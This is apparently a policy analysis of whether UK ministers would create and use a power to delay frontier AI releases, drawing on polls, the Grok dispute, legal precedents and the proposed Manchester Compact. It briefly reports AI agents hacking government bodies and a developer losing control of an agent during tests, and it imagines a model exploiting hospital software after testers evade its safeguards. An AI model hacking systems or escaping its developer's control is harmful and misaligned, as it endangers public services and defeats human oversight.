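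*UK Compass* makes the best case that AI already affects votes. People who had left Labour since 2024 were markedly more worried about AI than those who had stayed. People who wanted stronger regulation were also more politically active. In one strongly pro-regulation group, 57 per cent had signed a petition in the past year. But the petitions could have been about anything, and voters unhappy with the government tend to be unhappy about many things. *UK Compass* acknowledges that AI is not the only reason people are changing parties.

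AI may matter more to voters as part of an issue they already care about, above all work. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that six in ten people surveyed by Opinium in April thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates. A four-week hold would do almost nothing about job losses. Ministers who wanted to win votes by acting on AI would do better to start with retraining or redundancy rules.

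### The incidents of autumn 2026

In September and early October, news organisations reported that AI agents had attacked government bodies in three countries. Breese describes them as unpredictable agents built by American frontier labs. According to the reports she links to, an OpenAI agent hacked a public health body in Australia, and OpenAI's technology was also involved in the American case. In Canada, a research firm said only that agents had tried to hack a government website.

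A British hold would probably not have prevented these attacks, because it affects only British customers. It could have helped if a British customer had run the agents on a model launched a few weeks earlier, but nothing in Breese's account suggests that. A worldwide hold might have helped if the agents ran on a newly released model and testers had used the delay to look for this behaviour. It would have made no difference if a developer lost control of an agent during its own tests, as OpenAI did in July. The attacks make a stronger case for controls on how companies run agents, and for compulsory incident reporting, than for a release hold.

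Around the same time, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over what Coxon called AI companies' failure to "act responsibly". Breese credits the resignation with bringing superintelligence to wide public attention, and summarises Coxon's fear as being that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The resignation and the stated reason for it are established, but the prediction is one researcher's judgement, although Coxon had worked inside a frontier company. The resignation did not involve a model release, so a release hold would have had nothing to delay.

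The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and most benefits, forced the government to take some services offline in the last full week of November. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the attack was "enabled using AI tools", but ABC News reported that the authorities had not yet determined who was responsible. He also said there had been more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times.

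"Enabled" could mean that an AI agent carried out most of the attack, or that a criminal used a chatbot to write a convincing email. Burnham did not name a model. For a four-week British hold to have stopped the attack, several things would all have to be true:

- the attackers depended on a model launched in the previous four weeks;
- they got it as British customers and could not have used it from abroad;
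- AISI had found the relevant danger before the launch;
- no older or open-weight model would have done the job.

That combination is unlikely. If investigators found that the attackers had used a new commercial model whose weaknesses AISI had already reported, the case for a hold would be much stronger, but mainly for a hold that other countries also imposed.

### Has opinion changed?

Public worry about AI was already growing before the autumn. In July the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reported that adults increasingly thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In September, after a week of public warnings about AI, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a further rise. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that by early October three in five Britons said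 they were not fans of the AI giants. The incidents may have sped up the trend, but these polls cannot separate their effect from that of a year of news about jobs.

Comparing polls that ask different questions can easily mislead. In a December poll of 1,287 adults, before the incidents, YouGov found 75 per cent concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. In October 2026, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported a Censuswide poll of 2,000 British adults in which only 19 per cent called AI a threat to humanity. The gap reflects the different questions rather than a collapse in fear of AI, because many more people will say they are concerned about a possible danger than will call it a danger.

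Nobody appears to have repeated an earlier question about powers to halt AI in the same words since the autumn, which a proper comparison would require. The September and October polls came before the DWP attack, and Ipsos's November figures probably did too, because it usually finishes its interviews by the middle of the month. If the attack has changed British opinion, the evidence will come in the December and January polls. Support for regulation is already at 80 or 90 per cent and has little room to rise, so the number of people who name AI without prompting will be a better measure of any change.

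### Why support allows action but does not force it

Before a disaster, doing nothing is politically safer for a minister than proposing a hold power, even when nearly everyone would approve of one. Proposing it takes parliamentary time and means quarrelling with companies and perhaps Washington, and most of the voters who favour it won't notice. Doing nothing annoys a large majority, but only slightly, and few of them will remember at the next election.

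A serious incident would make it politically easier to introduce a power to halt dangerous AI, without changing many minds. Most of the public already favour such a power, so ministers would not have to win the argument first. Supporters would start to ask why the government did not already have it. It would also be harder for opposition parties to vote against the power and for companies to complain about it.

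Britain's gun laws followed this pattern. After each of two mass shootings, ministers acted quickly to ban the kind of weapon that had just been used. When a gunman killed 16 people in Hungerford in 1987, Parliament banned most semi-automatic rifles but left handguns legal. In March 1996 a gunman with handguns killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, and within a year Parliament had banned most handguns.

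An AI disaster could produce a hold power in the same way, but only if it looked like something a hold would have prevented. An attack like the one on the DWP is more likely to lead to spending on cyber-defence, and an escaped agent is more likely to lead to rules about laboratories. Supporters of a hold would be best placed after an accident involving a newly launched model that testers had warned about. They would also need a bill ready. After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017, few politicians opposed stricter building rules, but the main Act did not become law until 2022 because ministers first had to work out a new system of regulation.

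## Would ministers use a hold power if they had one?

Ministers would probably use a hold power in the cases where they needed it least, when the American government also wanted a delay or the company had more or less agreed to wait. If Britain alone wanted a delay, they would more likely accept some concessions from the company and let the launch go ahead. Their conduct in the 2026 dispute over Grok's sexualised images suggests the same. They threatened Elon Musk's X with a ban, but left the decision to a regulator that was still investigating nine months later.

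### Five days before a launch

Suppose Parliament has given a minister the power to delay a model's release in the UK for up to 30 days. A Californian company plans to launch a model worldwide on a Tuesday. On the Thursday before, AISI concludes that the model gives substantial help with cyber-attacks. In tests, it has found and exploited weaknesses in software that hospitals use, and the person directing it needed little skill. AISI's staff have also got round its safeguards. The company accepts the test results but disputes the conclusion, because it thinks attackers could do most of this with older models and its monitoring would catch the rest.

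Five days is very little time to settle that. AISI would have to show how much more an attacker could do with this model than with models already on sale. It could cast doubt on the company's monitoring, but it would not give the minister certainty. In November, AISI told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", The Straits Times reported.

De Zoete would brief Narayan on Thursday evening. The National Cyber Security Centre would advise on which British systems were most exposed. Government lawyers would ask whether the company had been given a fair chance to reply, because courts take this seriously even when ministers cite national security. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the Supreme Court quashed an order that cut an Iranian bank off from Britain's financial markets. The Treasury had given the bank no chance to respond beforehand and had singled it out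 from other banks that posed a similar risk. An AI company whose rivals' models were still on sale would make the same two complaints.

By Friday the decision would be Burnham's, even if Narayan signed the order. Burnham deals with the heads of the laboratories himself. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday before his November evidence to MPs. He would presumably ring this company's chief executive before anyone signed the order.

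The company would spend the weekend offering alternatives to a delay, such as stricter filters for British users or early access for the government's cyber-defenders. It would also call Reynolds and the White House, where officials would want to know whether American testers had found the same problem. British software firms that had planned products around the model would also complain to Reynolds. Security firms might be torn, since they would worry about the attacks but want the model for their own work. If the story leaked, some newspapers would accuse ministers of holding Britain back and others would ask why they were hesitating.

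### What the minister risks

| Decision | A serious attack follows | No serious attack follows |
|---|---|---|
| Order the hold | The minister can show that he acted, even if the hold did not stop the attack | Critics call the hold unnecessary, and he cannot prove them wrong |
| Let the launch go ahead | Investigators find AISI's warning and ask why he ignored it | Hardly anyone learns that he had a decision to make |

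A serious attack will probably not follow any single model launch, so a minister thinking only of his own position would usually allow the release.

If ministers had a hold power, a written warning from AISI would make it riskier for them to let a launch go ahead. Today they can truthfully say they had no power to stop it. With the power, allowing the launch would be their own decision, and a later inquiry could read the advice they received. This should make ministers more willing to act on a clear warning, but it would also give their staff a reason to discourage AISI from writing one.

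The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions has made it politically harder for ministers to do nothing about cyber risks in particular. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that on 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". A minister who had given that advice would struggle to explain why he then allowed the release of a model that his own testers expected to help attackers.

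Whether a hold serves the public is a separate calculation from whether it serves the minister. Under the earlier assumptions, a 30-day hold costs British customers £33 million in lost benefits. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which grades cyber incidents in Britain, estimated that the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the economy £1.9 billion. A hold would therefore be worth its cost to customers if it reduced the probability of one such attack by about 1.7 percentage points. A worldwide delay could plausibly do that, but it is much harder to see how a delay in Britain alone would.

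### If the company agrees to wait

If the company decides on Friday night that its safeguards need three more weeks, Narayan signs nothing. The company presents the delay as its own idea, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their own delays this autumn, and ministers are happy to let it do so.

The developer would probably delay the launch everywhere. Delaying only in Britain would cost it less, but it would have to tell German customers why their hospitals should use a model that was not ready for British ones. Or it might launch on time with the most dangerous cyber functions switched off.

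Ministers would risk almost nothing if the company agreed to delay the release, but they could still get a poor bargain. If AISI wanted four weeks and the company offered one, the government might accept one week to avoid a dispute. An order on the agreed terms would stop the company from changing its mind. But the company would not want to be the first developer to receive an order, so it would resist, and ministers would probably not issue it.

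### If Washington also wants a delay

It has become much more plausible in the past year that ministers would use a hold power. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach, although no law requires it.

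In this scenario, American officials call the company on Friday and it delays the launch. A British order would add little, but it would have few downsides, and Burnham could tell MPs that he had acted alongside an ally. He would probably sign the order if AISI asked him to.

The difficulty would come later, over who got the model first. When the White House asked companies in September to keep new models from British testers, it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report. A staggered release could follow the same order, with American banks and power companies getting the model while British ones waited, whether or not a British minister had ordered a hold.

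American officials might also be satisfied before AISI was. Ministers would then have to decide how far to trust an American test whose rules are not public. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the American testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An American clearance might therefore reflect political as well as technical judgement. Few British ministers would want to say so in public, and most would probably end their hold the same day the Americans did.

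### If Britain is alone

A hold would be hardest for a minister to impose if American testers had already cleared the model and the company refused to delay the launch. The minister would have until the night before the launch to sign the order, and the model would still launch on schedule outside the UK.

Opponents could then argue that the hold had left Britain less safe than if he had done nothing. Criminals abroad could use the model from Tuesday morning, and those in Britain could reach it by routing their connection through another country. Law-abiding British defenders would have to wait 30 days for a tool that finds weaknesses before attackers do. Smith made this point about the Cyber Bill, but it applies much more strongly to a hold. And if another developer published an open-weight model of similar ability, nobody could keep it out of Britain. Narayan acknowledged this in his October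 speech, saying that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island".

Supporters of a hold can reply that it would protect essential services, and it would if the flaw lay in the model's own agents. But the hospital in this example is in danger from other people's use of the model, so its own decision not to use the model makes no difference.

Supporters of a hold can also argue that it gives organisations time to repair their software, but this is true only if the delay is worldwide. Attackers have the model as soon as it launches anywhere, so a delay only in Britain gives British organisations no extra time. Access to the model before the worldwide launch would help them, and the government could ask for that without a hold.

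The argument from bargaining power is better. On the earlier assumptions, the company would give up as much as £180 million to avoid a 30-day British order, mostly because it fears other governments would copy it. A worldwide delay costs the company about £11 million a day, so a minister who was certain to sign could get it to delay the launch everywhere by about 16 days. If the company saw only a one-in-four chance of his signing, he could get about four days. These figures are invented, and they assume that a private agreement would not set a precedent. The example still shows how a threat could achieve more than the order itself, since even a short worldwide delay keeps the model from foreign attackers.

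The last reply is that other countries would follow, but they are unlikely to do so in time. They did follow one another quickly over Grok: Malaysia and Indonesia blocked it in early January 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk's X*, and British and European regulators opened investigations within weeks. But those governments could see the images. To act on a cyber risk, they would have to read AISI's evidence, weigh it against the company's and find a legal power of their own, which would probably take longer than 30 days. A British hold might still make it easier for other countries to support the next one.

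Ministers could quite easily justify threatening a UK-only hold to win concessions from the company, but the hold itself is hard to defend as protection against attackers who can use the model elsewhere. Exempting British defenders would remove the worst of the hold's harm, if the company were willing to supply them. A minister would most likely let the model launch in exchange for stricter filters and early access for the National Cyber Security Centre.

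### What ministers did about Grok

In December 2025 Elon Musk announced an image-editing feature for Grok on X, and people used it to digitally undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made three million photorealistic sexualised images, according to a letter with 48 signatures in TheyWorkForYou's *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (2026).

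Keir Starmer, then prime minister, responded with threats. He said he had asked for "all options to be on the table", including a possible ban on X in Britain, CBS News reported. On 12 January he told Labour MPs, "If X cannot control Grok, we will". His spokesman had been more careful, and would not commit to direct action against X when Byline Times (2026) asked about it. The government also kept posting on X. Kendall (2026) defended this in *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*, saying that 19 million people in Britain use X and many get their news from it.

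Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, brought into force an offence of creating intimate images of people without their consent, and promised to ban "nudification" apps. MLex's *UK plan to ban nudification tools might leave Grok scope unclear* (2026) reported Dame Chi Onwurah's warning that the ban might miss Grok, because it would cover only apps whose sole purpose is nudification.

Kendall left action against X itself to Ofcom, which opened an investigation the same day. She said the investigation "must not take months and months". Three weeks later Ofcom (2026) explained that such investigations typically take months and that the law sets a high bar for asking a court to block a site. It also said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act does not cover much of what chatbots produce. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet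 Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in mid-October, with no provisional finding.

X gave way in stages. It first limited image creation to paying subscribers, which Kendall called insulting to victims. City AM's *Trump official warns UK on 'Russia-style' X ban after Grok row* reports that Musk asked why the British government was "so fascist". Three days after the investigation began, X announced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. These did not fully work, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images when users told it that the subjects had not consented.

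Washington responded mostly with warnings:

- Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, said that sanctions legislation was "being drafted", according to City AM's *UK threatened with sanctions if Starmer blocks Musk's X*;
- Sarah Rogers, a State Department official, said "nothing is off the table" if Britain banned X, and the Telegraph reported that a travel ban on British officials was among the options;
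- Eastern Eye, also citing the Telegraph, described plans to question or subpoena Ofcom staff who visited the United States.

The administration was less united than this suggests. David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, said after a meeting in Washington that Vice-President JD Vance had agreed the images were "entirely unacceptable" (Sky News, *JD Vance agrees sexualised AI deepfakes 'entirely unacceptable,' Lammy says*, 2026). New Statesman (2026) argued that Luna's threat was empty because it did not come from the White House and American companies much larger than Musk's would oppose sanctions. Britain never blocked X, so that argument was not tested.

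Narayan now counts the dispute as a success, and said in October that he was proud to have stood up to "the richest man in the world". Ministers showed that American threats would not stop them from changing the law or backing their regulator, but they never had to sign an order against X. They could demand swift action in the Commons while Ofcom carried the legal risk and took the blame for the delay. A minister with a hold power would have no regulator to carry the risk or take the blame.

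X was also an easy company to quarrel with. Its owner regularly insulted the government, and no department depended on Grok. By contrast, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed agreements with the government, and officials want their newest models for public services and cyber-defence. On the other hand, a hold power would let a minister act within days, whereas Ofcom had to go through a long legal process before it could seek a blocking order.

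### Visible harm and forecast harm

*Grok Was Not an Accident*, by the online safety charity SWGfL, points out that peers had repeatedly raised the harm Grok did in Parliament. Parliament had also passed an offence of creating non-consensual intimate images in 2025, but ministers did not bring it into force until the images were widely reported. Since the law and the warnings were already there, ministers most likely acted because the victims had become visible.

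Jess Asato, a Labour backbench MP, was one of the people affected by Grok's sexualized images. She is suing Musk's company xAI for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). Patients who might suffer from a future attack on a hospital don't know who they are, so they cannot sue, speak to a newspaper or confront a minister in the Commons.

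A forecast of harm is also easier to dispute than harm that has already happened. X could argue about who was responsible for the images, but not about whether they existed. AISI's finding would be a judgement about what attackers might do, and the company would have equally expert staff who could contradict it. The images were also illegal, so ministers could say they were enforcing the law. A company that launches a powerful model after a bad test result breaks no law unless a minister has already signed an order to hold the release.

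Cyber-attacks lie somewhere between the two. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions showed people what it is like when a benefits service goes offline, and a minister could cite it when defending a hold. The minister would have no comparable event to cite if AISI had found that a model could help design a pathogen.

### What an unused power can do

A power that ministers never use can still affect what companies agree to. If AISI asks for two more weeks today, a developer weighs its launch date against its relations with the government. If a minister could order a 30-day hold, the developer would also have to consider that refusing could lead to one. It might send models to AISI earlier, fix a flaw it would otherwise have left for the next version, or move a launch without saying why. Little of this would become public, so the effect would be hard to measure.

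The Grok dispute provides some evidence. City AM noted in January that Ofcom had never used its strongest powers, yet X changed Grok within days of Ofcom opening its investigation. Ofcom can't take all the credit, because that same week two countries were blocking Grok and a new criminal offence was on the way.

A less well-known part of the same investigation is more convincing. Ofcom found that some users could see pornography on X without proving they were adults, a fault not directly connected with the Grok reports. When Ofcom raised it, X fixed it immediately, and Ofcom stopped pursuing that part of the case. The threat of a formal finding was probably enough. But the fix presumably cost X little, and a company would be more reluctant to postpone its most important launch of the year.

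From 1946 the Bank of England could, with the Treasury's authority, issue binding directions to British banks. It never used this power, and for decades bankers generally did what the governor asked. They also depended on the Bank for help in a crisis, so the legal power was only one reason they complied. AI companies need the British government much less than those banks needed the Bank of England.

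American practice in June 2026 is a closer comparison for a frontier model. The administration had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable that month, so when it asked OpenAI to stagger GPT-5.6, OpenAI knew what a refusal might lead to. A British minister would have no such example. If he let a launch go ahead despite a clear warning from AISI, the company would remember that the next time he threatened an order, and its competitors would probably hear about it too. He would therefore have a reason to sign an order even in an easy case, when the company or Washington already accepts the delay.

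## Which form of hold would meet the least resistance?

A public promise by AI companies to wait for AISI's test results before launching a model would meet the least resistance, because it needs nothing from Parliament and every minister could support it. But a company could break it without penalty. If ministers wanted the legal power to delay a launch, a short emergency power limited to national security would probably be the easiest to pass. Burnham would rather start with an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, whose published principles do not mention delaying a release.

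The promise and the access duty in the table are not release holds, but ministers could offer either as a substitute for one.

| Arrangement | Likely supporters | Likely opponents | What Parliament must do | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published promise to wait for AISI's results | Ministers, some companies | Campaigners for a law; the White House, if AISI tests first | Nothing | Any means of enforcement |
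| Legal duty to give AISI access | Most of the public, the business committee, Liberal Democrats | Reynolds, some companies, the White House | Pass a short Act, or add a clause to another bill | Any power to act on a bad result |
| Emergency power for national security, up to 30 days | Backers of the "kill switch", some Conservatives | Companies, Reform UK, ministers so far | Pass a short Act, or add a clause to a security bill | Protection from other kinds of harm |
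| Hold agreed with other countries | Burnham and Reynolds in principle, Anthropic | Trump, unless America leads it | Pass a power to carry out the agreement | Speed, and the freedom to act alone |
| Approval before every frontier release | Campaigners, large majorities in polls | Nearly all companies, ministers, most Conservatives | Pass a long Act and fund a regulator | Prompt access to harmless models |

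### A promise to wait

A developer would announce that it will give AISI each finished model and will not launch it in Britain until AISI reports or, say, 21 days have passed. No company would accept a hold without a time limit, because a slow tester could then postpone a launch indefinitely. AISI needs the finished model because developers often adjust a model until shortly before release, and a test of an earlier version may miss a new flaw.

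In the Seoul commitments of 2024, each company agreed to judge its own models. A promise to wait would require the company to hold a release until someone else had judged the model, though the company could then ignore that judgement. According to the peer, AISI reported its findings on Fable 5 before the launch, so such a promise would have changed nothing in that case.

Reynolds could support a promise because it is not a law, and Google could sign one with little difficulty because AISI has already tested its latest model. Campaigners would object that ministers had tried this before. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* (2024) that AISI could not access some developers' models before release, although the companies had agreed at the Bletchley summit to allow such testing. The science committee asked the next government to name the developers that had refused. More than two years later, Cavanaugh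 and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, still described AISI as relying on the laboratories' goodwill.

Goodwill would not have been enough in September 2026, when the White House asked companies to keep new models from British testers. American companies would probably insist that any voluntary promise to hold releases include an exception for requests from their own government, so the promise would not apply in that situation. Its main value is that a breach would be public, which would make it harder for ministers to keep defending voluntary measures.

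### A duty to let AISI test

Compulsory access has the broadest support of the five forms of hold. Kyle planned it, MPs on the business committee want it and 82 per cent of the public favour it. It would have been the natural compromise had Reynolds not rejected a compulsory testing law on 6 December.

A duty would also leave ministers with an awkward choice about timing. If a company had to hand over its model 30 days before a British launch, every frontier model, including the harmless ones, would face a 30-day wait that no minister had judged necessary. If the company could hand it over the day before, AISI would have no time to test it. Companies and AISI might both tolerate a notice period of one or two weeks, but a company that received a bad result on the last day could still launch the next morning.

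The US government might object more strongly to the access than to the delay, because in September it wanted its own officials to test models first. Parliament could avoid a direct conflict by requiring access only before a model's British launch, which would let American testers go first. A slow American test would then delay both the British test and the British launch.

### A short emergency power

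Ministers rejected a "kill switch" in September but left open narrower measures against national security risks. A narrow power might let a minister delay a launch once, for up to 30 days, if AISI advised in writing that the model could seriously help someone attack essential services or make a weapon capable of mass casualties. The delay would end automatically. In the meantime, the company could still supply the model to the National Cyber Security Centre and other approved defenders, which would answer much of Smith's objection that delay hurts defenders.

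A hold on releasing a model would work like the one British law already allows for takeovers. Under the National Security and Investment Act, officials have 30 working days to decide whether a deal needs a full investigation. If they open one, a minister can make an interim order that stops the companies from completing the deal or sharing sensitive technology during the investigation. The minister does not have to prove first that the deal is dangerous.

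The power's usefulness would depend on the standard of proof. Sobel's amendment required a reasonable likelihood of disaster, which AISI could seldom show days before a launch. The takeover law lets ministers open an investigation on a reasonable suspicion of risk. If MPs copied that standard, a minister could act while AISI was still unsure, but companies and Conservative critics of vague powers would resist the power much harder. Parliament could reassure them by keeping the time limit short. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations similarly lapse after 30 days at most, and after seven unless both Houses approve them.

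Security would also be the easiest argument for ministers to make this winter. The National Cyber Security Centre has said Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, The Straits Times reported. The government plans to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December, according to the Prime Minister's Office. America has a parallel in a bill, promoted by Rep. Lieu's office, that would give the federal government clear authority to shut down rogue models.

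The companies would still fear the precedent, but less than they would with any broader hold, because the European Commission can already restrict a model for longer and on wider grounds.

Ministers could not use a power this narrow against a model that helped fraudsters, encouraged self-harm or discriminated against job applicants. Like any hold in Britain alone, it would do little against attackers abroad. It would also depend on AISI having seen the model. Parliament could allow a hold whenever a company refused access, but Reynolds would recognise that as the compulsory testing law he has just turned down.

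### Approval for every release

A rule that no frontier model may launch without permission would protect the public most, because protection would no longer depend on AISI finding a problem in time or on a minister being willing to act. Polls suggest that most people like the idea.

AISI could not test every release at its present size. By April 2026 it had tested over 30 models in about two and a half years, or roughly a dozen a year. GovAI counted 375 releases by four companies in eight years, an average of 47 a year. Many of those were minor updates that a sensible law would exempt, but MPs would have to define "minor update", and every developer would have an incentive to describe its new models that way.

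Customers would also bear the cost of waiting for models that turned out to be harmless. Under the earlier assumptions, a 30-day delay costs them £33 million, so ten delays a year would cost £330 million. An emergency power would impose that cost only when AISI had found a problem.

A licensing system would need a regulator, a budget, agreed standards and a long bill that copyright campaigners would try to amend. It would also contradict the position Britain took in September, when G20 members backed existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). An emergency order signed by a minister would be consistent with that position because it creates no new regulator. Ministers are very unlikely to propose approval for every release, but campaigners who ask for it may make the emergency order look moderate.

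### A hold agreed with other countries

A joint hold by Britain, America and the EU would remove the best argument against a British one, because attackers could not use the delayed model from abroad and no country would lose access while its neighbours had it. Reynolds, who says no single country can pass an AI law, would have less reason to object. Companies would also face one decision instead of several.

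Britain would still need its own legal power to delay a release, because an international agreement does not by itself let a British minister stop a company from selling a product. Without that power, if the partners agreed to delay a model, Britain could only ask the company to comply. That might not matter if America had ordered the delay, but Britain would then be relying on an American decision.

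A group without the United States would be more independent but have less reach. If the £20 billion developer in the earlier illustration made 20 per cent of its sales in the EU and 5 per cent in Britain, a 30-day hold in both would cost it about £82 million, compared with £16 million for a hold in Britain alone and £330 million for a worldwide one. That loss might persuade it to fix the flaw before launching anywhere.

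Such a group has begun to form without Britain. In September, Finland and Norway launched an initiative for international control of AI. More than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Storbritannia vil lede utvikling av globale KI-standarder* (2026). The declaration called for AI to remain under human control and for mandatory measures before release. Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that Britain had not signed by 22 September. Burnham told the United Nations that day that he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker", as quoted by Hits Radio. Signing a text that Washington disliked would have made that role harder, but the declaration was closer to a release hold than anything Burnham has proposed since.

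### What is the Manchester Compact?

The Manchester Compact is the AI safety agreement that Burnham wants the G20 to reach during Britain's presidency. Breese reported that Burnham called the idea a "new global code" at the Labour conference in September. On 30 November, Burnham gave it the four principles he set out to the Liaison Committee.

| Principle | What it could add to a hold |
|---|---|
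| Human control of AI | A reason for governments to have some means of intervening |
| Transparency about risks and incidents | Earlier warning about a dangerous model |
| Independent verification of developers' safety work | Test results that several governments trust |
| AI for good | A case for giving defenders a model before the public |

Of the four, "AI for good" comes nearest to a hold. In the transcript Byrne published, Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate their models in the hands of good actors. A developer that gives hospitals and security teams a model a month before everyone else is delaying its public release. Burnham did not say that governments should be able to require such a delay.

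The timetable is short. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, when Britain takes over the G20 presidency. Britain would then spend 2027 negotiating, and leaders would agree the compact in Manchester that November. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, reports that Britain's first task will be to win consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI.

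Those standards could matter more to a hold than the principles do. If they only describe how to run a test, a minister will still have to decide alone whether a bad result justifies a hold. If they also set a level of risk at which a developer should not release a model, the minister could tell Washington and the company that the hold applies a standard other countries have accepted. Standards that set such a level will be much harder to agree, because every government would be limiting its own companies.

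### How have other governments and the companies reacted?

Most of the available evidence predates the four principles. In September a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, and AI executives argued for light regulation (TechRadar, *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*). On 2 September the G20's innovation ministers, including Britain's and China's, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies that included support for pro-innovation policy (Washington Examiner, *China built an AI empire for the global south*, 2026).

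Trump was blunter. Before meeting Xi Jinping on 24 September, he wrote of superintelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). China may not agree, since Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, found that Trump's position contrasted even with Xi's.

Yet Trump's administration accepts parts of what Burnham wants, as long as they are voluntary or keep models from common enemies. On 29 September Trump said he and the leaders of AI companies had signed an accord that included internal and external reviews of the technology, which overlaps with independent verification (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). In May his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America and China would set up a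 protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors, which overlaps with Burnham's fourth principle (GCSP, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*). A compact with only these two elements could probably get American support, but it would not bind developers.

China may like the idea of global rules but not want Britain to write them. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in China. This gives China its own forum and less need for one in Manchester.

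The EU's attitude has to be inferred from what it and its members have done. EU law already lets the Commission restrict models, so a compact would benefit the EU mainly if it brought other countries closer to European rules. Germany and Ireland have signed a stronger text. European governments will presumably support Burnham's principles but find them a little weak.

The companies have said different things to different audiences. Burnham told MPs that some people in the laboratories thought intervention was needed, but Politico's analysis, as Enikos summarises it, lists warnings from the technology giants among his difficulties. It also lists disagreement inside his government, which fits the difference between his tone on 30 November and Reynolds's six days later.

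### Does the compact prepare the ground for a British power?

In principle, agreed standards would give a minister criteria to apply, and rapid incident reports would provide evidence. A foreign government that had endorsed independent checks would find it harder to complain when Britain acted on one.

For now, the compact mainly gives ministers a reason to wait. Burnham has put international principles ahead of a British bill, and the G20 works by consensus, so any member can weaken the text or delay it. G20 agreements are not legally binding, so even a successful summit would give Britain principles but no power to delay a release. If the summit fails, ministers could say that the world was not ready.

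*UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (Reuters, 2026) paraphrases Burnham as saying that waiting until the November 2027 summit would be too slow. But the steps he has announced on the compact before then are publishing standards, talking to companies and offering them AISI's help, all of which are voluntary. His reasoning also applies to a law that waits for the summit. Barker suggests, judging by Burnham's first four months in office, that Burnham's timeline could shift dramatically.

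Politico compares his plan with Gordon Brown's G20 presidency in 2009, when Brown brought leaders together in London to strengthen financial regulation. That precedent is an argument against waiting for international agreement, because Britain legislated first. Parliament passed the Banking Act, which gave the authorities lasting powers to take over a failing bank, in February 2009, two months before the London summit. G20 leaders endorsed international standards for such powers in 2011. Acting first was easier for Brown because the banks were in Britain and had already failed, so it was obvious what law was needed and why.

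The next King's Speech, probably in 2027, will be a good test of whether the compact helps or delays legislation. If the speech includes a frontier AI bill, that bill could be before Parliament when the leaders arrive in Manchester, and the bill and the compact would support each other. If the speech contains only a promise to consult after the summit, the compact will have postponed the power.

### What could ministers offer the companies?

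Ministers could make a hold more acceptable by giving developers something they want in return, such as a role in setting standards. At the G7 summit in 2026, AI executives proposed that governments share some oversight responsibilities with them through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that leaders should agree, provided that government and civil society join the process and the results are enforceable. Companies would help write the tests, and governments would be able to act on them. However, the executives' offer to share in writing standards is far from accepting a minister's order to delay a launch.

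A hold with a fixed deadline would probably appeal most to developers. AISI would have, say, 21 days to report, and if it missed the date the company could launch without fear of an order. American drug companies accepted a comparable arrangement in 1992, when Congress let the medicines regulator charge them fees and the regulator committed to review deadlines. The companies paid more but knew when they would get an answer. AI developers also plan launches around dates. However, a company could hand over a difficult model late, or answer questions slowly, so that the deadline passed before AISI had finished, and the law would have to pause the countdown when that happened.

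Ministers could also recognise American tests, so that AISI repeated only the parts it doubted. This would save the companies time and might calm Washington, though it would do little for British safety if the American results stayed secret.

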